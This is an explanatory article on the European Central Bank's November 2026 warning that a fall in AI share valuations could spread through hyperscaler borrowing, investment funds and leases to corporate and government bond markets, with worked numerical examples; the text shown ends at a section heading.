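# How a fall in AI valuations could spread to corporate credit, investment funds and government bonds, according to the European Central Bank

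## What the ECB warned of in November 2026

The European Central Bank (ECB) is the central bank of the European Union countries that use the euro. Its main task is to keep prices stable, but it also looks for weaknesses in the financial system, which is made up of the banks, funds, insurers and markets that channel savings to borrowers. In November 2026 the ECB and its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, warned that one such weakness had developed around artificial intelligence (AI). Investors pay very high prices for shares in AI firms, and those firms now borrow heavily to build data centres. If the share prices fell sharply, the losses might reach holders of other companies' bonds, savers in investment funds and the taxpayers of governments that need to borrow, even if they own no AI shares.

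### The speech and the Review

The ECB gave the warning in two statements, two days apart. The first was *Risks and resilience in the euro area financial system* (2026), a speech by Vujčić on 16 November at Frankfurt Euro Finance Week, an annual conference for the financial industry. ECB vice-presidents use this conference to preview the bank's next report on financial risks, as Vujčić's predecessor, Luis de Guindos, told the same audience a year earlier in *Financial stability in the euro area* (2025).

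Vujčić's main message, according to Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026), was that European business needs more money from markets and non-banks, and that stronger safeguards must come with it. (A non-bank is a financial institution other than a bank, such as an investment fund, hedge fund, insurer or pension fund.) The danger from AI was part of his case for those safeguards. "A reassessment of the AI narrative may trigger an abrupt repricing in markets," he said, and the losses could bring "a surge in investment fund redemptions, increasing the risk of forced asset sales". A repricing is a rapid change in market prices when investors revise what they expect or how much risk they accept. A redemption is an investor's withdrawal of money from a fund, and a forced sale is one that the seller makes to raise cash or cut debt, whatever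 the price.

The ECB's later statement is its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published on 18 November. The ECB prepares the Review twice a year with help from a committee of the European System of Central Banks, which consists of the ECB and the national central banks. The Review's stated purpose is to make policymakers, the financial industry and the public aware of systemic risks, meaning risks to the financial system as a whole. Its chapters cover the economy, markets, banks and non-banks. Two of its shorter studies are about the debt financing of AI and big technology firms' growing presence in the euro bond market.

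In the foreword, Vujčić wrote about AI firms' growing debt and about circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer who then buys the supplier's products. He wrote that such deals make "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". An outsider cannot easily tell how many chips the customer would have bought with its own money. Vujčić also called budget repair overdue and pointed to the growing number of government bond investors who borrow to invest and react quickly to news. Unlike the speech, the foreword does not mention redemptions or forced sales.

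News reports sometimes mix these texts with a third. *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), in The Brussels Times, attributes to the Review Vujčić's remark that risks "remain elevated, given persistent geoeconomic uncertainty and growing exposure to AI", but the remark is not in the foreword. Colliander (2026), in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, reports it alongside the press release the ECB issued the same day.

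The ECB uses the Review to describe vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that would make a shock do more damage, and does not forecast a crash. Its warnings are conditional, saying that markets could turn "should news on the rate and form of AI adoption disappoint". Vujčić's foreword gives no date or probability for a fall. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reported that the ECB compared the AI boom with the dotcom boom, but according to Colliander, the ECB did not go as far as calling AI a bubble.

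The Nasdaq, an American share market with many technology firms, fell 10 per cent that week, its steepest weekly fall since 2020, according to Croucher (2026) in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, an analysis for Newsweek. Croucher attributes the fall partly to a leadership crisis at the chipmaker Nvidia, high interest rates, and the test of valuations that came with the stock market debut of the AI developer Anthropic. The fall does not prove the ECB's warning right, because the warning was mainly about how a fall in shares would affect other markets.

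### Shares, bonds and funds

To follow the warning a reader needs a handful of market terms. The figures in this part are invented for illustration.

A share is a part of the ownership of a company. If a firm has 100 shares and earns €1,000 a year, it earns €10 per share. If the shares trade at €300, investors are paying thirty times present earnings. This multiple is a common way to express a firm's valuation, which is its price relative to its present or expected earnings. Investors who pay thirty times earnings usually expect the earnings to grow. If they lose some of that confidence and will pay only twenty times earnings, the share price falls to €200, even though the firm's earnings haven't changed.

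A bond is a loan that investors can trade. A company that sells a ten-year bond for €1,000 at 4 per cent pays the holder €40 a year and returns the €1,000 at the end. Those payments are fixed, so only the bond's price can change. If new bonds of the same risk and length start to offer 5 per cent, nobody will pay €1,000 for one that pays €40 a year. Its price falls to about €923, because at that price the €40 a year and the gain when the company repays the full €1,000 together give the buyer a return of 5 per cent a year. This overall return is called the yield. When yields rise, the prices of existing bonds therefore fall, and they fall further for bonds with more years left. With one year left instead of ten, the price of this bond would fall by less than €10.

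A sovereign bond is a bond issued by a national government, such as France's ten-year bond. Investors treat the yields on the safest sovereign bonds as a baseline and demand higher yields from other borrowers. If a safe government bond yields 3 per cent and a company's bond of similar maturity yields 4.2 per cent, the company's credit spread is 1.2 percentage points, or 120 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). The spread compensates lenders mainly for the risk that the company fails to repay. When investors grow more worried, the spread widens and the bond loses value, even if the company has not missed a payment.

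Leverage means borrowing to hold more assets than one's own capital could buy. An investor with €20 who borrows €80 can hold €100 of assets, five times the capital. If the assets lose 10 per cent of their value, the investor loses €10, half the original capital, and is left with €90 of assets on €10 of capital, a ratio of nine to one. To get back to five to one, the investor has to sell €40 of assets to repay debt, probably when others are doing the same.

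An investment fund pools the money of many savers and buys assets on their behalf. If a thousand people put in €1,000 each, the manager has €1 million to invest. Many funds let savers withdraw at short notice. If a hundred of them take their money out, the manager must find €100,000, and once the fund's spare cash runs out, the manager has to sell assets or borrow.

These terms distinguish two ways of losing money in an AI downturn. An investor has direct exposure by owning AI firms' shares or debt. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reports from the Review that AI firms now issue bonds in euros to pay for data centres, so their debt matters more to Europeans than it once did. Shares are still a large exposure, as American technology and AI firms make up between 16 and 26 per cent of the shareholdings of euro area non-banks, according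 to ECB figures cited by Colliander. A household with savings in a fund that owns these shares bears the same kind of loss through the fund. According to The Brussels Times' *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors* (2026), Vujčić said in the speech that households were becoming more vulnerable in this way because a rising share of their savings goes into funds that hold AI assets.

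Investors are indirectly exposed to AI if they own assets that AI investors may have to sell. For example, a pension fund might hold no AI assets but own the bonds of a Spanish electricity company. An investment fund owns the same bonds and a large block of AI shares. When the AI shares fall and savers withdraw their money, the fund's manager sells the electricity bonds because buyers for them are easier to find. The bonds drop in price and the pension fund records a loss, though nothing has happened to the electricity company. The ECB does not think that a fall in AI assets would hurt banks much directly, but banks lend to non-banks and borrow from them, so trouble in the funds could still spread to banks.

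### The warning as five claims

This section reconstructs the warning as five claims, based on the two statements and the reports on them. Neither Vujčić nor the ECB set it out as a numbered argument, and the order and some of the connections between the claims are not the ECB's.

1. AI share prices rest on forecasts that may fail. Valuations "depend on very ambitious earnings expectations", Vujčić wrote in the foreword. Businesses might adopt AI more slowly than investors hope, cheaper AI models might undercut the leaders, or the money for expansion might become harder to raise.
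2. The building of AI depends on borrowing. The hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run very large cloud and AI data centres, used to pay for construction out of profits. This year most of them have spent more than their operations bring in. They have turned to the bond market, and they have also made more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, binding promises of future payments that accounting rules do not yet record as liabilities.
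3. A fall in AI shares would hurt AI debt, and then other corporate debt. The profits that are supposed to justify the share price are also supposed to repay the lenders. Investors who mark down the one have reason to ask for a wider credit spread on the other, and they may then look again at what they charge every other company.
4. Funds that hold both shares and bonds would have to sell. Savers who see losses withdraw, and managers sell whatever they can.
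5. Government bond markets, already under strain, would suffer too. Long-term government yields in the large advanced economies stand at their highest in two decades. France's ten-year yield passed 5 per cent in October for the first time since 2002.

Reports on the borrowing repeatedly cite a projection that the big American technology companies will invest $5.5 trillion by 2030. Morningstar presents the figure as Vujčić's estimate, while Croucher describes it as forecasts that the ECB cites. The figure is projected spending rather than existing debt, and nobody knows yet how much of it will be borrowed.

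The ECB states some of these connections much more explicitly than others. It said that a change in sentiment could spread losses from share markets to bond markets, because debt now pays for so much AI construction. The speech is just as explicit that redemptions could lead to forced sales. The ECB's wording is more general on how losses could spread from AI firms' bonds to those of ordinary companies. The overview of the Review mentions "risks of spillovers across asset classes and geographies", and a separate study examines what would follow if the narrow credit spreads on corporate bonds widened again. An AI downturn could widen them, but so could an oil shock or a recession.

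Of the links to AI valuations, the one with government bonds is the weakest. Vujčić presented AI and sovereign debt as separate risks that had both grown, and linked them partly through competition for capital. AI firms and governments are seeking very large sums from the same investors, so AI borrowing might raise governments' costs or crowd out other investment by taking up the available funds. Vujčić raised this as a question and did not claim that it was already happening. A crash that stopped AI firms from borrowing would ease this competition, so a *fall* in AI shares would have to hurt government bonds in another way, most obviously by leading funds and leveraged investors to sell them to raise cash. Vujčić did allow for this sort of trouble. *ECB varnar* (Colliander, 2026), an account of the speech, reports his warning that the risks in AI, government debt and non-banks could strike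 together, so that losses and shortages of cash pass from one market to another.

### How the warning changed in a year

The ECB had already warned about AI share prices at the same Frankfurt conference in November 2025. De Guindos said then that high prices for technology and AI shares could set off a correction that spilled over into connected markets, according to Poslovni dnevnik's *Vujčić*, a Croatian report comparing the two speeches. His list of weaknesses, as quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), began with "high valuations and concentration in financial markets", followed by loans to firms that tariffs might damage and government debt in some large economies. In the Review that followed, the ECB put stretched valuations first among its sources of risk. Investment Executive described this as a shift in focus from tariffs to overvalued shares.

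By May 2026, non-banks were prominent in the ECB's warnings. The ECB said in that month's Review that leverage and cash shortages among non-banks could add to market stress, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Vice-President Vujčić Ties Market Finance Push to Stronger Safeguards* (2026).

Most of the individual risks in the November 2026 statements were therefore familiar, as Vujčić acknowledged, but two of them, AI and sovereign debt, now "stand out very prominently compared to the situation a year ago". According to Colliander's account of the speech, Vujčić no longer saw the AI risk as mainly one of stretched share prices. Financing for AI had moved from shares towards debt, and investors' holdings had become more concentrated. Possible competition with governments for capital was new to the ECB's analysis.

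The change also linked the ECB's older concern about non-banks to its concern about AI. Private credit funds, which make loans that do not trade on public markets, and private equity funds, which buy stakes in companies away from the stock exchange, now finance a growing share of AI infrastructure. Vujčić was concerned that these funds may be highly leveraged and disclose little, and that banks and insurers have ties to them. The ECB's warning, which in 2025 could be read as advice about the price of technology shares, a year later also applied to lenders, some of whom may never have thought of themselves as investors in AI.

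## How AI share prices could fall and who would lose first

Investors in a fast-growing company pay mostly for profits expected years ahead, so its share price can fall sharply just because forecasts change. Market analysts expect earnings per share in the technology part of the S&P 500, an index of 500 leading US-listed companies, to grow by around 45 per cent a year over the next three to five years. Christine Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, cited this forecast in a letter of 6 November 2026 to two members of the European Parliament.

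### What 45 per cent a year does to a price

A hypothetical share shows how much the price depends on expected earnings growth. The share earns €10 this year and pays no dividends. An investor wants a return of 10 per cent a year and plans to sell the share in three years for twenty times its annual earnings at that point. If earnings grow by 45 per cent a year, they will reach about €30.50 in three years (€10 × 1.45 × 1.45 × 1.45). The investor would then expect to sell the share for about €610 and could pay up to €458 for it today.

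Suppose the investor now expects earnings to grow by 25 per cent a year. After three years they would be only 1.95 times as high, at about €19.50. The expected sale price drops to €391, and the most the investor can pay today is €293. The share has lost about 36 per cent of its value.

That percentage depends only on the ratio of 1.95 to 3.05, so a different final multiple or required return would produce the same fall, provided it stayed the same before and after the forecast changed. The price falls on the day investors revise their expectations, even though the company's profits still nearly double. If investors look five years ahead, the same cut in growth lowers the price further, by 52 per cent, because earnings then multiply by 3.05 instead of 6.41.

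In practice the final multiple would probably fall too, because investors tend to pay less for each euro of earnings when a company grows more slowly. If the investor expects 25 per cent growth and a sale at fifteen times earnings, the share is worth €220 today, less than half its earlier value.

### What could cut the forecasts

Lagarde's letter lists several events that could leave revenues short of expectations. One is price competition from a cheaper open-source AI model, which anyone can download and run. If businesses can get similar results from it for much less money, the leading developers have to cut their prices or lose customers, and their revenue can miss forecasts even while AI use grows.

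She also named shortages of energy, chips and grid capacity, which would limit how much AI firms can sell. A cloud company that has paid for a finished data centre and its chips earns nothing from them without a grid connection. Such shocks would affect AI shares differently. A cheap open-source model would hurt firms that sell access to their own models but help their customers, and a chip shortage might let chipmakers charge more.

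Slow adoption of AI, weak productivity gains, disappointing profits or a worsening geopolitical climate could also trigger a fall, according to *Drivers of investor behaviour in highly valued equity markets* (Baudino, Bosio and colleagues, 2026) in the May 2026 Review. An earlier ECB study, *What's behind the resilience of US equity prices* (Grothe, Manu and Tomov, 2025), named surprises in the economic data as another trigger.

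Such surprises can reach share prices through interest rates. The ECB noted in the November Review that major central banks have been tightening policy and that markets expect further rate increases. When safer investments pay more, investors want a higher return from shares too. In the example above, raising the required return from 10 to 12 per cent lowers the price from €458 to €434, a loss of 5 per cent. The loss would be larger if the final multiple also fell, but a fall in expected growth does far more harm than a modest rise in rates.

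Lagarde cited market reactions to recent disappointing results and spending announcements from large American technology firms as evidence that investors are already nervous. Spending plans matter because companies spend cash now for earnings that may not come. The reactions show that prices respond to doubts about the returns on AI, but they don't show which of her triggers is most likely, and she gave no probabilities.

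### How a few firms' losses reach many savers

Most of the best-known share indices weight companies by market value, so the largest companies affect them most. In August 2026 Nvidia was worth more than $5 trillion, and Alphabet and Apple more than $4 trillion each, according to Ara's *ECB experts warn that the AI bubble is close to bursting* (2026). A passive fund buys the shares in an index in proportion to their weights, without judging whether they are cheap or expensive. Many passive funds are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which savers can trade on a stock exchange like shares.

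Suppose that seven technology firms make up 30 per cent of an index and a saver has €10,000 in a fund that tracks it. Of that money, €3,000 is in those firms. If their shares fall by 36 per cent, the saver loses €1,080, almost 11 per cent of the investment, even if every other share price in the index stays the same.

Investors call Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla the Magnificent Seven. Their dominance of widely held global indices such as the MSCI World is a significant risk for euro area investors, according to *The AI boom*, a 17 August post on the ECB's blog (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026). Households that save through low-cost ETFs may not realise how concentrated these funds are, because a fund with "world" in its name and hundreds of companies in its portfolio looks diversified.

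Weighting by market value also makes concentration grow automatically. When Nvidia's price rises faster than the rest, its share of the index rises too, and a larger part of new savings in an index fund goes into Nvidia. A fall reverses this, and the fund doesn't have to sell anything because the weights shrink with the prices. It has to sell mainly when savers withdraw money or the membership of the index changes.

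Membership changes when a large company first lists its shares in an initial public offering (IPO). The November Review includes a special feature on the subject, Scommegna's *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing* (2026). IPOs have increased sharply. Kitson's *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash* (2026) reports the ECB's warning that such increases often come when a market is near its peak and can shift significant risks onto less experienced retail investors. Euronews summarised the point as a possible sign of late-cycle exuberance.

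Founders and early backers know their company better than the public does, and they have the most reason to sell when the price is high. If the company's value falls after the offering, the investors who bought shares bear part of the loss that the founders and early backers would otherwise have borne.

Index funds also expose people who never chose to buy the shares. Liverance (2026), in *Your Index Funds Will Soon Be Forced to Buy This $1.4 Trillion*, reported on 11 November that a company about to list at a value of up to $1.4 trillion would enter the biggest index funds within days or weeks of its first trade. If a new company makes up 2 per cent of an index, a saver with €10,000 in a fund that tracks it soon owns €200 of the company's shares, bought at whatever price the market has set. The fund buys them with new savings or by selling a little of its other holdings.

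A wave of IPOs is weak evidence that a fall is near. Nobody can identify a market's peak until it has passed, and AI firms have another reason to list. Lagarde wrote that firms in the AI supply chain now rely heavily on outside finance. Selling new shares also reduces the amount they have to borrow, so a large offering can make lenders safer while leaving more of the risk with savers.

### Who holds the shares

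Euro area households have about €440 billion of exposure to the seven firms at market values from the third quarter of 2025, according to Andersson and colleagues. Insurers and pension funds have about the same exposure, according to Reuters' report on the post, *AI market correction is coming, ECB blog predicts* (2026). Euro area investors hold most of these shares through investment funds, and few own them directly.

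A fall of 36 per cent would cost households about €158 billion. Lagarde's letter cites a European Commission estimate that European households save around €1.4 trillion a year, so the loss would equal about six weeks of saving. The comparison is rough because the Commission's figure is for Europe and the exposure figure is for the euro area. Households as a group could absorb the loss, but the damage would depend on how unevenly it fell and on what savers and funds did next.

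A fall in AI share prices would hurt people who bought late the most, because they lack earlier gains to offset their losses. Baudino and colleagues found that euro area investors doubled their holdings of all shares over the past decade and quadrupled their holdings of American ones. About 70 per cent of the American increase came from changes in value, mostly rising prices, and 30 per cent from net purchases. If the American holdings were worth €100 in 2015, they were worth €400 ten years later, with €210 of the increase from changes in value and €90 from new money. Even if the whole €400 then lost 36 per cent, investors would have €256 left, which is €66 more than the €100 they started with and the €90 they added.

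New European money went into US share funds for much the same reason that share prices rose. Baudino and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the forces behind weekly fund flows, and found that the main one in recent years was the American economy, including the AI boom and related investment. Disappointment about AI would therefore weaken share prices and demand for shares at the same time.

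People who own the shares, or units in a fund that holds them, would see the loss first, usually within a day. So would many people with insurance or a pension. The value of a unit-linked insurance policy follows a fund, and a defined contribution pension depends on how the member's investments perform, so in both cases the saver bears the loss. Where an insurer has promised a fixed payment, its own capital takes the loss before the customer does.

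People who own no shares might lose next, because households that feel poorer may spend less. Baudino and colleagues thought the effects on consumption and the economy could be significant, because household ownership of funds is growing fast. Andersson and colleagues added that a fall in US share prices could affect confidence, the cost of finance and hiring in the euro area. Neither group quantified these effects.

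### Why ECB economists think a fall is likely

Andersson and colleagues, five economists at the ECB, wrote in a post that "a correction of current stock market valuations is likely", whether or not today's prices are irrational. The post presents their own views, which may differ from the ECB's.

The economists start with the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, or CAPE, which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. For the US market, it is close to its record high. They then offer two explanations of why new technologies tend to make share prices rise and then fall.

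The rational explanation, which comes from the finance researchers Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, is that uncertainty itself can make a share valuable. An investor can lose no more than the price of the share, while the gain has no clear upper limit. Compound growth adds to the effect. If a firm's earnings are certain to grow by 25 per cent a year, they multiply by 3.05 in five years. If annual growth is equally likely to be 5 per cent or 45 per cent, the average rate is still 25 per cent, but earnings multiply by either 1.28 or 6.41, which average 3.84. The uncertain firm's expected earnings are therefore about 26 per cent higher. On this view, investors who bid up Nvidia's shares twentyfold after 2022 may have been making a reasonable bet on a very large gain.

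The fall comes from a change in the kind of risk as a technology spreads. While few businesses use it, its failure would hurt only a few companies, and an investor can guard against that by owning many others. Once the whole economy relies on it, a failure would hurt nearly everything the investor owns. Owning many companies no longer helps, so investors demand a higher risk premium, the extra return they want for holding a risky asset. This can lower share prices even while profits grow. In the earlier example, if investors came to expect a final multiple of thirteen instead of twenty, the share would lose 35 per cent today even if earnings tripled as forecast. Andersson and colleagues allowed that profits could grow fast enough to outweigh the higher premium, but wrote that in past booms the premium has tended to have the larger effect.

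Their other explanation is behavioural. Overconfident investors push prices above what the companies are worth. When their confidence fades, prices can fall even further than in the rational case.

The argument is of limited use as a forecast. Andersson and colleagues wrote that the timing of a fall is unknowable and that prices could rise a long way first, so shares might cost more after the correction than they do now. An investor who sold in August because of the post could therefore end up poorer than if they had kept their shares, even if the fall happens. The historical evidence is also thin. The examples are railways, electricity and radio, and the internet, all of which spread widely and saw their shares fall, so they cannot show how often a technology spreads without a crash. The argument is still useful to a central bank, which has to prepare for a fall even if it cannot predict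 when one will happen.

They also worried that central banks and governments would have much less room to cut interest rates or support the economy with public money than they had after the dotcom crash. In their worst case, shares fall at the same time as wider market trouble that policymakers cannot easily calm.

### The case that earnings justify the prices

The leading firms' strong profits are a good reason to doubt that a large fall is coming. Grothe and colleagues found that expected earnings growth and investors' appetite for risk drove up American share prices after 2023, despite higher interest rates. Actual earnings also rose, and CaixaBank Research's *Innovation, expectations and vertigo* attributes part of the S&P 500's gain in 2025 to them, although prices rose faster than profits.

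Oninvest's *Fear of lost profits led to inflated valuations of bigtechs, ECB confident* reported that an ECB spokesperson called valuations questionable but did not think the market was in a bubble, because today's AI companies are highly profitable, earn money from many other businesses and have little debt. The companies have since borrowed heavily, which has weakened the argument about debt.

High CAPE ratios are also less alarming for fast-growing companies, because the ratio compares today's share price with average earnings over the past ten years. If a company's earnings have grown by 20 per cent a year after inflation, that average is only about half its current earnings. A share priced at thirty times current earnings then has a CAPE of about sixty.

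*The AI boom is not a bubble*, a Financial Times column that The Irish Times republished in 2025, defends the prices on different grounds. It argues that a bubble requires some mania or irrationality, and that investors who overestimate a new technology or back the wrong companies have only made a mistake. The large technology firms also have sound reasons to spend. AI threatens Alphabet's search business and Meta's social networks, so spending on it works as insurance for businesses worth trillions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate but that spending too little was the greater risk.

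That may explain the spending better than it explains the share prices. A company that spends heavily to protect its existing profits does not earn more by doing so, and its shareholders bear the cost. The spending does support the sales of chipmakers such as Nvidia while it continues. Knowing that a loss came from an honest mistake also does not help a saver much. According to the column, the boom could still end in a bust.

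Its most useful evidence is that Meta and Alphabet then traded at 25 to 30 times earnings. If a share costs 27 times earnings and its price stays the same while earnings grow 45 per cent a year, after three years it costs about nine times earnings, which would be very cheap for a leading company. Investors who expected such growth would have paid more. Analysts may have forecast slower growth for these two firms than the figure Lagarde cited for the technology index, but judging by these prices, investors do not pay in full for the most optimistic forecast.

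The 36 per cent fall in the first example assumes that investors believed the whole forecast. If the price reflected growth of only 30 per cent a year, a cut to 25 per cent would lower it by 11 per cent. The size of a fall depends on the gap between what happens and what the price already reflects, and nobody can observe the latter directly. The 45 per cent forecast is good evidence that expectations are high, but much weaker evidence of how far prices would drop.

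### Why Lagarde ranks shares ahead of debt

Lagarde wrote that if AI firms suffered a shock, the losses would probably reach the euro area mainly through falling share prices and market contagion, the spread of losses to markets that have little to do with AI. She expected this because euro area investors' exposure to AI-related debt "remains low for now".

European shares are much cheaper relative to earnings than American ones, and Andersson and colleagues found little sign of AI excitement in markets where older industries dominate. They therefore thought a crash was less likely to start in Europe. But they expected a fall in US shares to pull European prices down as well, because the two have historically moved closely together. Past correlation may exaggerate this danger, since some of the correlation comes from shocks that struck both economies at once, such as the pandemic. Baudino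 and colleagues saw a further risk that worsening sentiment would spread to European companies' bonds as well as their shares, making it more expensive for those companies to raise money.

Lagarde's ranking fits the holdings. Households alone have hundreds of billions of euros in the seven firms' shares, and shareholders take losses before lenders do. However, she gave no figure for the debt. She wrote that AI firms' bond issuance is still at an early stage, and she expected it to grow substantially over the coming years as companies other than the hyperscalers began to borrow too.

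## How AI firms borrow, on and off their balance sheets

Until 2024, the largest American technology companies paid for most of their investment with cash from their own operations. The five big hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) invested about $380 billion in 2025 and will probably invest roughly twice as much in 2026, according to *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, a Chicago Booth article by Stefan Hepp, who teaches there. As a result, most of them now spend more than their operations bring in.

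### Why cash flow no longer covers investment

How much the big American technology companies will have to borrow to invest the forecast $5.5 trillion by 2030 depends on how fast their cash flow grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the forecast covers the five years from 2026 to 2030 and that their operations generate $750 billion in cash in the first year. With no growth, they would have $3.75 trillion over the five years and would need another $1.75 trillion. With growth of 10 per cent a year, the shortfall would be about $900 billion, and with 20 per cent there would be none, all before dividends.

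Disappointing AI revenue would therefore lower the companies' share prices and, unless they cut their plans, increase the amount they need to borrow.

The companies could sell new shares instead. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a January paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, explains why this is unattractive. AI share prices swing widely, companies can sell shares on good terms only for short periods, and new shares reduce existing owners' stake in the company. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees expected firms to turn to debt. By October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), another BIS paper, described firms financing a rising share of AI investment with long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements.

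Hyperscalers issued an average of about $28 billion of corporate bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, and about $120 billion in 2025, according to Chicago Booth. Colliander reports that they have issued more than $200 billion so far in 2026 in the American market alone, and now compete with financial companies to be the largest issuers.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses a broader measure that takes in other borrowers too. Debt issuance tied to advanced computing passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in the whole of 2023, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, an article for Fortune. Such borrowing now makes up about 31 per cent of the investment-grade bonds that non-financial companies issue, up from less than 6 per cent. (Investment-grade bonds are those that rating agencies consider relatively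 safe.)

### Bonds, loans, leases and guarantees

A hyperscaler that issues an ordinary bond borrows in its own name, records the debt immediately and can repay it from any part of its business. A lender to Alphabet, for example, can count on income from search advertising even if a particular data centre loses money.

Developers build many of the data centres that hyperscalers use, and they repay their lenders out of the rent. A loan to one of these developers is riskier than a loan to a hyperscaler because it usually depends on one site and its tenant. Banks provide some of the loans. The riskier portions of the debt go to high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending vehicles, according to the Fed report that Lichtenberg describes.

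Private credit is a type of lender, so it overlaps with the other categories. A private credit fund negotiates each loan directly with the borrower and usually holds it until the borrower repays. This suits data centres because the fund can write terms for particular risks, such as a late power connection. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8 per cent of all private credit lending. The average AI loan was $169 million, compared with $90 million in other sectors. AI loans made up only about 5 per cent of the average fund's lending.

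A hyperscaler promises to pay rent under a lease and to buy chips, electricity or computing capacity under a purchase contract. Many purchase contracts are take-or-pay, so the buyer owes the money even if it no longer needs the goods. A guarantee requires the hyperscaler to pay only if something goes wrong.

| Form | Who owes the money | In the hyperscaler's accounts | Estimated size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
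| Ordinary bonds | The hyperscaler | Debt from the start | $520 billion | Chicago Booth |
| Project and data-centre loans | The data centre's owner | Usually not its debt | $250 billion | Chicago Booth |
| Private credit | Developers and other AI borrowers | Usually not its debt | $200 billion | Chicago Booth |
| Leases signed but not begun | The tenant | A liability once the lease begins | More than $1 trillion | Lichtenberg, from the Fed |
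| Take-or-pay contracts and guarantees | The firm that made the promise | Mostly outside the balance sheet | More than $2 trillion | Lichtenberg, from the Fed |

Adding the rows would not give total debt, because a developer's loan and the lease that supports it are both claims on the same rent, which would be counted twice. The private credit figure is also Hepp's estimate of a market that nobody can fully observe.

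A deal from June 2026 combines several of these forms. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created a separate company to raise $35 billion for Anthropic's computing capacity. As the Chicago Booth article explains, this company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose own accounts do not show the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the company sells the chips. Broadcom, which makes the chips, has promised to cover the shortfall if the sale does not raise enough to repay the senior lenders, who are paid first.

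Broadcom's guarantee allowed the company to borrow at close to Broadcom's own rates. But Hepp considers the guarantee weakest in the conditions that would trigger it, because Broadcom earns its money by building AI chips and would probably have to pay just when demand for them had collapsed.

### How a lease becomes a liability

Data-centre leases are the clearest example of a commitment that acts like debt before it appears as debt on the balance sheet. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes the usual structure.

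1. Investors set up a separate company, often a joint venture, to build and own a data centre. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake and signs a long lease.
2. The new company borrows from private credit funds and other institutions. The promised rent gives these lenders a reason to expect repayment.
3. During construction the hyperscaler is already bound by the lease but records no liability for it. American accounting rules require one only when the asset comes into use.
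4. The data centre opens. The hyperscaler now records the present value of the rent as a liability and its right to use the building as an asset. It pays the rent, and the owner uses the money to repay the lenders.

Meta used this kind of structure for Hyperion, a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80 per cent of the joint venture, which kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The bonds were rated A+, well within investment grade, and yielded 6.58 per cent. If the venture had borrowed the whole $27 billion at that rate, the interest would be about $1.8 billion a year.

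A data centre under construction has no income to justify such a rating. According to the BIS, such debt can have investment-grade features because the lenders have a claim on the assets and highly rated hyperscalers provide guarantees. The venture's lenders therefore rely largely on the tenant, although the tenant has not borrowed from them.

In a hypothetical lease, a firm agrees to pay $10 billion a year for 15 years, or $150 billion in all. Money due later is worth less today, because a smaller sum invested now would grow to the same amount. At an interest rate of 6 per cent, the payment due in one year is worth $9.4 billion today and the payment due in 15 years is worth $4.2 billion. All 15 payments together are worth about $97 billion today.

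Suppose the firm has $200 billion of assets, financed with $50 billion of debt and $150 billion of its owners' capital. Its assets are 1.33 times its capital. When the data centre opens and the lease begins, the firm adds $97 billion to both its assets and its liabilities. Its debt and lease liabilities rise from $50 billion to $147 billion, and its assets rise to nearly twice its capital. Until then, the balance sheet leaves out the lease commitment, which makes up two-thirds of the $147 billion.

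The firms disclose these leases in the notes to their accounts. Moody's Ratings (2026), a credit rating agency, used the notes of five hyperscalers to count $969 billion of committed lease payments at the end of 2025. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not begun. That was up from $231 billion a year earlier and equalled 113 per cent of the firms' debt as Moody's calculates it. Fortune (2026) reported that these commitments will move onto the balance sheets over the next several years as the leases start. That will happen even if AI does well, though Moody's expects higher earnings to soften the effect.

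The ECB worries that the leases will begin after earnings have disappointed. The debt behind the AI buildout would then gradually appear on the firms' balance sheets, and their leverage and credit ratings would worsen, as Lichtenberg reports from the Review. A firm cannot cancel a binding lease on a half-built data centre just because demand for AI has weakened.

A shorter lease also reduces the liability that the firm records. If the hyperscaler in the example committed to only four years, with an option to renew that it was not reasonably certain to use, it would record a liability of about $35 billion instead of $97 billion. It would be committed to paying less rent, so the owner's lenders would bear more of the risk that it leaves. They may ask for a guarantee from the hyperscaler, which would then take back part of that risk.

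According to Colliander, the Review describes another mismatch, in which debts run for longer than the economic life of much of what they finance, above all advanced chips. Aldasoro and colleagues, by contrast, saw long-term borrowing as a good fit for long-lived data centres.

Both descriptions can be right, because a data centre combines a durable building with equipment that goes out of date quickly. Aldasoro and colleagues use the rule of thumb that equipment makes up three-quarters of the cost and the building the rest, so a $10 billion data centre would include $7.5 billion of equipment. If the owner borrowed the full $10 billion and repaid it evenly over 15 years, it would still owe about $6.7 billion after five. Faster chips displace older ones every two or three years, and nobody yet knows what a used one is worth, as the Chicago Booth article points out. After five years, the lenders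 would probably depend far more on the tenant's rent than on what they could get by selling the building and equipment.

### Why the ECB counts $4 trillion and the Fed $3 trillion

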